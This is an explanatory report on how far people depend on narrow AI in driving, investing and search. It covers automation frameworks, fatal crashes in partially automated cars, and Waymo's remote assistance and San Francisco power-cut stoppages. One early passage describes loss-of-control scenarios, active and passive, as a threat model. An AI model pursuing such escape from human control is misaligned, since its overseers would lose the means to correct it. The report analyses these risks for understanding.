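# Human dependence on narrow AI in driving, investment and web search, and whether it puts computers in control

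## What narrow AI, dependence and control mean

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built for one kind of task, such as steering a car or ranking web pages, rather than for most tasks. People now leave much of their driving, investing and searching for information to such systems. Software keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Online services choose a client's mix of shares and bonds based on her answers to a questionnaire, and search engines determine which web pages a person sees first. Few users could explain how these systems work.

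In its simplest form, the worry is that people cannot do without these systems and do not understand them, so the systems are in charge. Some thinkers have seriously held something close to that conclusion. The argument needs the unstated premise that whatever people can neither do without nor understand governs them. Whether that premise is true depends on what "cannot do without" and "in charge" mean, and both phrases have several meanings in ordinary speech.

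### Narrow and general AI

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, defines narrow AI as a model or system designed to perform "only one specific task or a few very similar tasks". One of its examples is the ranking of web search results. Lane-keeping software in cars and robo-advisers in investing also fit this definition. A robo-adviser is an online service that uses rules to choose and maintain a portfolio based on a client's answers to questions.

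The same review describes general-purpose AI as learning patterns from large amounts of data and then performing many different tasks, such as summarising text, generating images and writing computer code. This is a weaker notion than artificial general intelligence, or AGI. AGI has no agreed definition, but according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review, the term usually refers to a possible future system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. "Narrow AI" has historically meant the opposite of AGI. According to *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), if the context or required behaviour changes even a little, somebody usually has to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system to restore its performance. For example, lane-keeping software that follows painted lines needs more engineering before it can follow an unmarked farm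 track, and it cannot be adjusted to choose bonds.

An AI system's range can fall anywhere between one task and all tasks. A scheme that Morris and colleagues published in 2023 has only two categories of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this two-way split in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) and proposed five degrees instead, based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. The highest degree covers the entire range of human cognitive tasks.

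Even on a finer scale, how general a system looks depends on how its task is described. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that a system looks very general if its use is described as "social media" and much less so if it is described as "next-token prediction", which means guessing the next fragment of a text. On the broad description, a routine for encrypting data ought to count as more general still. The same paper mentions a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI in financial terms. By that measure, Aladdin, the investment system of the asset manager BlackRock, and probably the algorithms of AdSense, Google's service for placing advertisements on websites, would be much more "general" than language models. Hardly anyone would accept a definition with that result, but the examples show that a system can affect a great many lives by doing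 one kind of thing.

The word "narrow" has become looser since language models began doing work that specialised software used to do. Bengio and colleagues describe ChatGPT as several models joined to a chat interface and web access. By 2026 people ask such general systems questions they would once have typed into a search engine, and also what to do with their savings. Search engines also show answers from a language model above their links. In these cases "narrow" describes the task more than the system, as when someone asks a general chatbot which pension fund to choose. This makes little difference to dependence, since the user would miss the help with the task if the service went away.

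Whether an AI is narrow may matter more for control than for dependence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes a system's autonomy (its independence of action) from its generality and its intelligence, and holds that systems with all three are the hardest to control. A robotic lawn mower has autonomy but little generality or intelligence. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would have high autonomy and, within its field, high intelligence. On this account, its risk of loss of control would still be negligible because its generality is low.

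That judgement is plausible if the danger is a machine escaping its operators' control. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control scenario as one in which general-purpose systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A car that can only drive is unlikely to cause this. But they also define a passive loss of control, in which the broad adoption of AI systems undermines human control because people rely on them too much for decisions or other important functions of society. This definition does not require the systems to be general or especially clever. The worry about cars, portfolios and search engines is of this passive kind, so the systems' low generality does not resolve it.

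### Reliance and dependence

Reliance means acting on a system's output without checking it. Dependence is how much worse off people would be if they lost the system, given their remaining alternatives.

A person can rely on a tool without depending on it. A driver who follows a route app along a road she has known for years relies on the app, because she turns at each prompt without thinking about it. She does not depend on it, because she would get home just as well if her phone died. If she uses the same app in the same way at night in a strange city, with no map in the car, she also depends on it, because she could not easily find her way without it.

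A person can also need a program without relying on it. Suppose a tax office accepts returns only through one program. A bookkeeper who checks every figure the program produces does not rely on it, but she still cannot do her job without it.

Reliance is how people behave, so an observer can in principle see it, for example by watching whether a driver looks at the road sign before she turns. Dependence concerns what would happen if she had to manage without the system. Establishing it requires knowing what alternatives she has, such as a paper map in the glove box, a remembered route or a passer-by who could give directions, and how well each would serve. Counting how often people use a system is therefore not enough to establish either reliance or dependence. Dependence can also differ between people who use the same product. A commuter who stops using her route app may lose a few minutes,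 whereas a courier firm that has planned all its rounds around the app may lose a week's business. Dependence can also grow over time without anyone choosing it, because the alternatives can decline while the system stays the same.

Reliance and dependence are neutral terms here. Almost nobody checks a pocket calculator's answers, and there is rarely any need to. Reliance becomes a problem when the system is less dependable than its user believes, and dependence becomes a problem when the system fails or its owner exploits the fact that people cannot stop using it.

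### Dependence and control

The electricity grid is a very clear case of dependence. Without it, refrigerators warm up, water pumps stop, and hospitals have power only until their generators run out of fuel. Most of the people who depend on it could not explain how engineers balance supply and demand from second to second. The grid therefore meets both conditions in the simple worry, but it makes no decisions for the people who use it, such as what to cook or whether to read or watch television.

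Dependence gives power to whoever can withdraw the thing depended on. An electric utility, for example, sets a price and can disconnect a household that does not pay it, and in a shortage its operators choose which districts lose electricity. That power belongs to a company or a government, so describing the situation as rule by the grid would hide the people who hold it.

Control can also exist without dependence. A traffic light at a quiet crossroads determines when a driver may go, but she would be hardly worse off if the council removed it.

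Lack of understanding, the other half of the worry, is not subjection either, as the grid again shows. But it does affect control indirectly, because a person who cannot tell a bad decision from a good one will not know when to step in.

Bengio and colleagues define human autonomy in a way that covers both dependence and control. Their definition requires that people can in practice form their own beliefs, values and aims and act on them, that they are free from undue outside influence, and that they have real options for changing their situation. A person may lack options even if nothing is steering her, or may be steered away from options she has.

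### Four questions about control

"Who is in control?" is too coarse a question for a system that several parties design, own, use and regulate. It helps to break it into four:

- Who sets the system's aim?
- Who makes each decision?
- Who can override it in time?
- Who can end or replace it at a bearable cost?

This report uses the questions to compare cars, markets and search engines. They are not an established test and do not produce a score. Here, a machine "makes a decision" when its output, rather than a person's choice, determines what happens next. The phrase does not imply that the machine has a mind.

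A household thermostat is a simple example of how they work. If the householder sets it to 20 degrees, it might switch the boiler on when the room falls below 19.5 and off when it rises above 20.5. She has set the aim, but only within limits fixed by the manufacturer. The device holds the temperature at one sensor, and she cannot set it to hold down her gas bill instead. The thermostat makes each decision to switch the boiler, perhaps dozens of times a day, without her approval and usually without her noticing. She can override it by turning the dial, and she usually has time to do so because a house takes hours to grow cold. But if she is away in a hard frost and the boiler fails to start, the pipes may burst before she knows there is anything to override. She can also replace the device for a modest sum, or remove it and work the boiler by hand.

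A thermostat makes every decision within its task, but nobody would say it controls the house. So a machine is not in control merely because it makes the decisions.

If the same thermostat is in a rented flat, inside a locked box to which the landlord has the key, the tenant cannot set the aim, override the device, or replace it without moving out. The landlord now has nearly all the control that the householder had, although the thermostat works exactly as before. Inspecting the device alone would not reveal this difference, which is why each question begins with "who" and why the answer may be the user, a firm, a public authority or nobody. If nobody can stop a process in time, people have lost control of it, but it does not follow that the machine or anything else has gained control over them.

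Dependence affects whether people could end or replace the system, because the worse off they would be without it, the harder it would be to give up. The simple worry that dependence puts computers in control is right to that extent, but the answer to this one question doesn't settle the other three.

### Types and levels of automation

The closest framework to these questions in the research literature comes from engineering psychology. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. They distinguish four types of function that a person would otherwise perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different level, from fully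 manual to fully automatic. The scale for selecting decisions has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer offers no help. At successively higher levels, it suggests one course of action, acts if the person approves, or acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At the highest, it acts without regard to the person.

The thermostat is highly automatic in all four functions. A search engine is highly automatic in gathering and analysing pages, but it leaves the user to choose a link and act on what she finds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a similar contrast in finance between an AI adviser that can only recommend trades and one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars on its own, though both might run the same analysis.

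The framework therefore draws finer distinctions than simply asking who makes each decision, and its step for a timed veto also touches on who can override the system. It does not cover who sets the system's aim or who can get rid of it. The designer of a cockpit or control room can take both for granted because the employer has settled them, but a person using a search engine owned by a distant company cannot.

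*What to Automate* (2013) defines the level of automation as "the division of control between the human and the automation", with a higher level meaning more automated control. That wording suggests that the total amount of control is fixed, so the person loses whatever the machine gains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, whose six grades of autonomy for AI agents adapt a scale from the car industry, likewise hold that more autonomy always means less frequent or weaker outside direction. For moment-to-moment direction this is nearly true by definition. But the householder who stops tending her boiler gives up only switching it on and off. She still controls the dial and can throw the device out. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) fits this case better because it grades autonomy by the role left to the user. It also treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the system is,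 so a developer could give the same model more or less freedom to act without consulting anyone.

Another reason Parasuraman and colleagues gave for choosing carefully what to automate is that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. Someone with a thermostat no longer stokes a fire or switches the heating on and off, but she now has the smaller and duller job of noticing when the house stays cold.

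## Driver assistance: the driver as supervisor

The driver of a car that steers itself has to watch for failures, much as a householder with a thermostat does. The householder has hours to notice that the boiler has failed, but at highway speed the driver may have only a few seconds to notice a problem.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). A Level 1 system controls either speed or steering. At Level 2, called partial automation, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. A Level 3 car monitors the road itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when it alerts her. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, needs no driver within set areas and conditions. Ford's BlueCruise, General Motors' Super Cruise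 and Tesla's Autopilot are all Level 2 systems, and so is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised).

### How partial automation works

Partial automation combines two older features. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver chose and slows the car behind slower traffic. Lane centring steers to keep the car between the painted lines.

*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes Ford's BlueCruise system in a 2022 Mustang Mach-E. The car has five radar units behind its bumpers and a camera at the top of the windscreen that finds lane lines and objects. A second camera, on the steering column, tracks the driver's eyes. The software combines the readings from the radar and the windscreen camera into one estimate of what is ahead, a step engineers call fusion. It then adjusts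 the speed to keep a set distance from the vehicle in front and steers to stay in the lane. BlueCruise allows hands-free driving only on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph.

Stationary vehicles are hard for this equipment to identify. Radar measures the speed of moving objects well, but it also picks up echoes from overpasses and bridge supports, which approach at the same speed as a stopped car. A car that braked at every such echo would often brake hard for no reason, and the car behind might hit it. The problem gets worse at higher speeds because the software has to determine whether to brake from farther away, where its sensors are less reliable. Ford therefore designed the cruise control so that above 65 mph it does not slow for any vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. The owner's manual warns that the system is not meant to avoid crashes, but it does not mention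 this limit.

Automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes when a crash is imminent, has no such cut-off. But it needs a high level of confidence from radar and camera together. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems to reach that level when a car approaches a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark, which leaves the driver as the only safeguard.

### How many cars have it

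The NTSB cites a study by regulators and carmakers that found lane centring in 54% of 2023-model cars and adaptive cruise control in 68%. The study covered manufacturers that account for about 80% of the US passenger fleet, but not Tesla. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, in 2025 more than two million Fords had BlueCruise or some of its elements.

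Figures on use are scarcer. Ford claims a billion hands-free miles in five years (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024), a research body that US insurers fund, reports that most drivers switch partial automation on only occasionally. If the system disappeared, they would drive the whole way themselves, as they already do on most trips. They therefore depend little on partial automation, though they can rely on it very heavily while it is on.

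### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem with this arrangement decades before such cars existed. Her paper "Ironies of Automation" (1983) dealt mainly with industrial plants, whose designers automated whatever they could because they considered human operators unreliable. The operators kept the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice meant watching the machine and taking over when it failed.

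Bainbridge cited vigilance research which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Taking over is also hard, because manual control skills fade without use, and more reliable automation gives the operator less practice. An operator who has only been watching also has a poor picture of what the process is doing. Yet she has to step in when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation.

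A driver is in some ways worse off than a plant operator, because she has no special training and far less time to diagnose a fault. But most drivers still drive by hand most of the time, so few can have lost much skill through partial automation yet. Inattention is the more pressing problem, and researchers have measured it.

### What drivers do while the car steers

For *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) lent Volvo S90 cars to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. They collected the data between November 2016 and May 2019. The cars had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel. Analysts coded video from inside the cars for distracting activities such as handling a phone, using the car's screen, eating and grooming. The table gives the share of highway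 driving time that drivers spent on these activities, with the total hours of Pilot Assist use in brackets.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% (1.6 h) | 16.8% | 18.8% (1.0 h) |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% (2.4 h) | 9.6% | 24.7% (0.6 h) |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% (18.0 h) | 18.7% | 33.7% (7.9 h) |

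At first, groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but later they were more distracted. Group C was distracted for about a third of its Pilot Assist time from the start. Volvo updated the software between groups, so it held the lane more continuously for B and C and gave C more urgent warnings. But the researchers also recruited drivers who used highways more for group C and stressed the system's benefits when training them, so it is unclear from the study what caused the difference.

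The evidence that drivers grow careless with time is based on very little driving, since groups A and B together used Pilot Assist for only 1.6 hours in the last two weeks. The finding that group C was highly distracted is better supported because it is based on almost 26 hours of use, but the difference from driving by hand was statistically significant only in the first two weeks.

A much-repeated figure from this research is that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month. It concerns the ten drivers in group A and comes from a correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), made after IIHS found errors in the coding of the original video. The correction gives the increase as relative to the start of the study, but in the tables of Reagan and colleagues, 17 is an odds ratio relative to driving by hand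 in the same weeks. Relative to the first two weeks, the odds rose almost tenfold. Hands-off driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of Pilot Assist time, but the whole group did less than four minutes of it in the last two weeks. Group B's drivers hardly ever took both hands off the wheel.

A second study with MIT covered far more automated driving. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a short while, it showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, and finally stopped the car and locked the driver out of the feature for the rest of the trip.

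Over some 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. In about half of these cases, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64%, because drivers had learned when to nudge the wheel. Around the reminders, they also increasingly looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel. Sixteen warnings escalated to a lockout, 12 of them with the same driver, so one person can be much more dangerous than the average suggests.

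Many owners also overestimate what their cars can do. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users. In the survey, 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

### The BlueCruise crashes

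In March 2026 the NTSB reported on two crashes from early 2024. In both, a Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary vehicle at night at over 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the system braked or steered.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford struck a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a highway. The Honda's driver, who died, had been drinking, which may be why the car had stopped there. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's screen. He spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the screen. The other second was split among three glances at the road, none longer than 0.4 seconds. The monitoring software rated him attentive throughout. It gave a warning only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer.

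In Philadelphia eight days later, a driver going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit a stopped car and pushed it into another, killing the drivers of both. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also showed cannabis. She was probably using a phone held in line with the road, so the monitoring software recorded her as looking ahead. If no traffic was in the way, she would have had the stopped cars in view for about five seconds at 72 mph, and nearly eight at 45 mph. Her car's sensors registered the stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but the confidence of the detection was too low to trigger braking.

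The investigators attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance: the driver trusted the system beyond what it could do and so failed to watch it. They attributed the Philadelphia crash to the same cause, together with alcohol. They also said that the system's inability to respond to the stopped Honda contributed to the San Antonio crash, and that Ford's failure to limit the car's speed contributed to the one in Philadelphia. The Philadelphia driver might well have crashed in any car. The San Antonio crash is the clearer example of how partial automation affects attention, because the NTSB attributed that driver's failure only to distraction and overreliance.

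Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford replied it would take the recommendations seriously, and that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This does not address the criticism of the design. Ford relied on drivers to compensate for a known limitation, and its monitoring failed to detect that they had stopped watching.

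Company documents from 2018–19 reviewed by The Wall Street Journal show that Ford knew during development that some drivers stopped paying attention or failed to respond to warnings. Ford told the newspaper that it had improved the displays and alerts before the launch. It also said that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but whether they will is disputed.

### Other inquiries in 2026

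Similar crashes have happened with other systems. In September 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, opened an investigation into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai. Five crashes into stopped vehicles had killed three people and injured 11, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026).

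NHTSA also has two open investigations into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026). One, from October 2025, covers 2.9 million cars and followed more than 50 reports of traffic violations. The other, escalated in March 2026, covers 3.2 million cars and concerns whether the system fails to detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility. House Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi cited 43 videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas. The videos suggest that some drivers sleep at the wheel, but they cannot show how often.

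In October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

A driver's account or an early report can be wrong about what the system was doing. After a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) calls the system Full Self-Driving, while Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls it Autopilot. In two other fatal crashes, Teslas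 were stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped, so outsiders cannot tell why.

Crash totals alone do not show which systems are more dangerous. The NTSB notes that Tesla accounts for about 85% of the partial-automation crashes that manufacturers reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. But Tesla learns of most of its crashes from data its cars transmit, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum.

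### Does it prevent crashes?

Distraction would matter less if partial automation prevented more crashes than it caused, but the evidence that it prevents any is weak. IIHS compared police-recorded crashes in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022. Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking rear-ended other vehicles 49% less often than Rogues without these features. The reduction was 62% for Rogues that also had partial automation, which looks like a further benefit.

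However, the apparent benefit was as large on slow roads, where partial automation is of little use, as it was on fast ones. It was also greatest in the dark, and the cars with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. In a separate analysis of insurance claims, emergency braking and collision warning again reduced damage, but partial automation added no measurable benefit. Neither set of records shows whether partial automation was on when a crash happened, and newer systems may do better. The studies therefore provide no clear evidence of a benefit, but they do not rule one out.

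Emergency braking largely avoids Bainbridge's problem because it reverses the roles. The system monitors the driving and brakes only if the driver has not done enough. Drivers rarely notice it, so it gives them little reason to relax, and most leave it on all the time. The Associated Press reported that at the March hearing on the Ford crashes, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called hands-free systems a convenience and said automatic braking had proven effective at reducing deaths.

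Both Fords also had emergency braking, but it did not activate. Standard tests of such systems against a stopped car had gone only up to about 50 mph. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, and to start braking before impact at up to about 90 mph. The NTSB calculated that if a car traveling at 74 mph braked hard 146 feet from a stationary vehicle, it would hit it at about 39 mph. Slowing that much would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to under 1%, according to one estimate the NTSB cites.

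### Design remedies

The usual remedy for inattention is to monitor the driver. In the Tesla study, reminders changed drivers' behavior, but much of the change was that they nudged the wheel sooner. A camera comes closer to measuring attention, yet Ford's camera classified both drivers as attentive in the seconds before they crashed. The NTSB wants Ford's monitoring to add up short glances away from the road over a longer period, and to distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone in the same direction. The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates cars for safety, already makes detecting repeated glances away from the road a requirement for its top ratings. No one yet knows how many crashes better cameras will prevent.

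Another approach, shared steering, lets the driver adjust the car's position within its lane without switching the system off, which gives her a reason to keep her hands involved. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners who watched videos of highway situations. Owners of cars with shared steering were 48% less likely to say they would carry on hands-free while passing a weaving pickup truck. These were stated intentions, and the survey compared Ford and Nissan owners with General Motors and Tesla owners, who may differ in other ways. BlueCruise allows shared steering, but neither driver in the two fatal crashes steered.

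Other measures would work even if the driver were not paying attention. Ford let drivers switch off emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set the speed-limiting feature up to 20 mph above the posted limit. The NTSB asked Ford to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, and to allow less speeding.

### Who controls a partly automated car

The driver sets the main aim by choosing where to go and how fast to cruise. The manufacturer decides how the system pursues it, including how to weigh a missed hazard against a false alarm. Ford chose the 65 mph limit for stationary vehicles on its customers' behalf, and the manual did not tell them about that choice. A manufacturer can also change the system after the sale. In the Boston study, Volvo dealers installed both updates during routine maintenance, although the researchers had not requested them.

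While partial automation is on, the software makes nearly all the moment-to-moment decisions about speed and steering. The driver decides when to use it and can override it at any time by braking or steering. Pressing the accelerator also overrides it, even when that is a terrible mistake, as the Texas crash shows. To override it in time, the driver has to be watching, and hours of smooth driving give her little reason to watch. The NTSB concluded that both Ford drivers had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and begin to avoid it. Neither was paying attention, so nobody corrected the software during that time.

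A driver can easily give the system up by switching it off or canceling the subscription, which for Full Self-Driving is $99 a month in the United States. Regulatory pressure can also force changes on a whole fleet, as in 2023, when Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention. A driver who stops using partial automation has to steer for herself on the highway, but she will usually have had plenty of recent practice.

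## Driverless taxis and the people behind them

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to supervise it, and the passenger cannot steer or brake, so the software has to detect problems by itself. When its confidence is low, it requests help from staff who may be on another continent. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading such service in the United States.

### How a driverless taxi decides

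Suppose a driverless taxi is approaching a junction where the traffic lights have gone dark. It carries a map that the company made by sending cars with human drivers through the city before opening the service. The map shows lanes, kerbs, stop lines and the position of each traffic light. The car finds its position by matching its sensor readings to the map, and the software predicts from the map that this junction will have a working light.

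A driverless taxi has cameras and radar, like a car with partial automation, and its cameras also read signs and the colour of traffic lights. It also has lidar, which measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. Lidar helps detect stationary vehicles because it measures an object's shape even if the object has never moved. The software combines the sensor readings into a list of nearby objects, each with a position, size and speed.

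Next, the software predicts what other road users will do. A van on the left might wait, go straight on or turn across the taxi's path, and the software estimates how likely each is. It then compares several paths the taxi could take, weighing collision risk, traffic law and progress towards the destination. The car follows the best path only briefly, because the software repeats this cycle many times a second. Developers trained much of this software on recorded driving instead of writing rules for it, so the reasons for a particular choice can be hard to trace.

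When a traffic light is out, Waymo's cars follow the rule for a four-way stop, where drivers go in the order they arrived. But a car may also request confirmation from a person that it is safe to proceed, according to the company's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026). The car then waits for a reply.

### Remote assistance

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's remote assistance agents give advice when a car requests it, but do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. The software can use or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A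 specially trained team in the United States handles collisions and dealings with the police.

Calling a remote agent's answer "advice" can understate how much it matters. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The human check introduced the error when a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The software could have rejected that information but relied on it.

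Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need such help, and all seven refused to say, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the driving depends on people. Waymo did tell the senator that its staff had never moved a car remotely on a public road. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but had done so only in training.

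### The size of the service

Waymo operated in 15 US cities by November 2026, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The company said it was serving "over half a million trips each week" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide*, 2026). A recall earlier that year covered its whole fleet of 3,871 cars. The figure of 70 remote agents dates from February, when the fleet was more than a fifth smaller.

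State data make the company's ride count plausible. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in California alone in September, or about 357,000 a week. The cars are also concentrated there. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles.

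### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo's latest safety analysis covers over 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was 95% for crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

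Waymo made the comparison itself. It takes its own crashes from the reports that companies must file with federal regulators, and estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The estimate draws on police records and adjusts for where the cars drive, since some streets are more dangerous than others. The analysis counts every crash regardless of fault, so nobody has to judge who caused it. Waymo (2025) lists data files that outsiders can download to check the calculations.

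Independent criticism has been fairly general. Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. A more specific problem is that, according to Hubbard, Waymo's taxis now drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. Some of the reduction in injuries may therefore come from empty taxis rather than better driving, since a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be hurt. But Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, a measure that depends much less on who was in the taxi.

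The figure for serious injuries is less certain because the numbers are small. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes, which implies that its cars had about three, compared with the 58 human drivers would have had. Three more crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to about 90%. The evidence also has a gap on freeways. An earlier edition of the analysis compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on surface streets only, and the company's worst trouble with regulators in 2026 concerned freeways.

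None of this seems large enough to cancel an 82% reduction on city streets, although a comparison by someone other than Waymo would be more convincing. But crash rates don't measure the harm a stopped car can cause.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation of PG&E, the local electricity company, cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. At some point between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. In its filing, Waymo reports no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

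At about 5 pm the cars began to send far more confirmation requests than usual, and the agents fell behind. Some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Over the whole period the fleet had 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops with other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself.

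This figure from the filing is the number of stops, and some cars must have stopped more than once, since only 829 were in the area. Several accounts misreported the figure as more than 1,500 stalled cars, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary from the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026).

People had to fetch the cars that did not recover. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 and that first responders moved two. The city's own records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The agency thinks this is probably an undercount, because staff in an emergency put their main duties ahead of record-keeping.

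The cars also got in the way of emergency services. One blocked the road outside the burning substation at 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests, and firefighters had to move it. Another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. A third blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire in Chinatown. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. The calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

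The SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven of the 42 incidents, once for 41 minutes. The agency acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the power cut. Most of that day's emergency calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

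### Did the mayor stop the cars?

Accounts differ on whether Waymo paused its service before or after Mayor Daniel Lurie asked it to. Two days later, Lurie told reporters that he had called Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, to ask her to "get the cars off the road immediately", and that the company had complied. In its filing, Waymo put the pause at about 5:55 pm and did not mention a request from the mayor.

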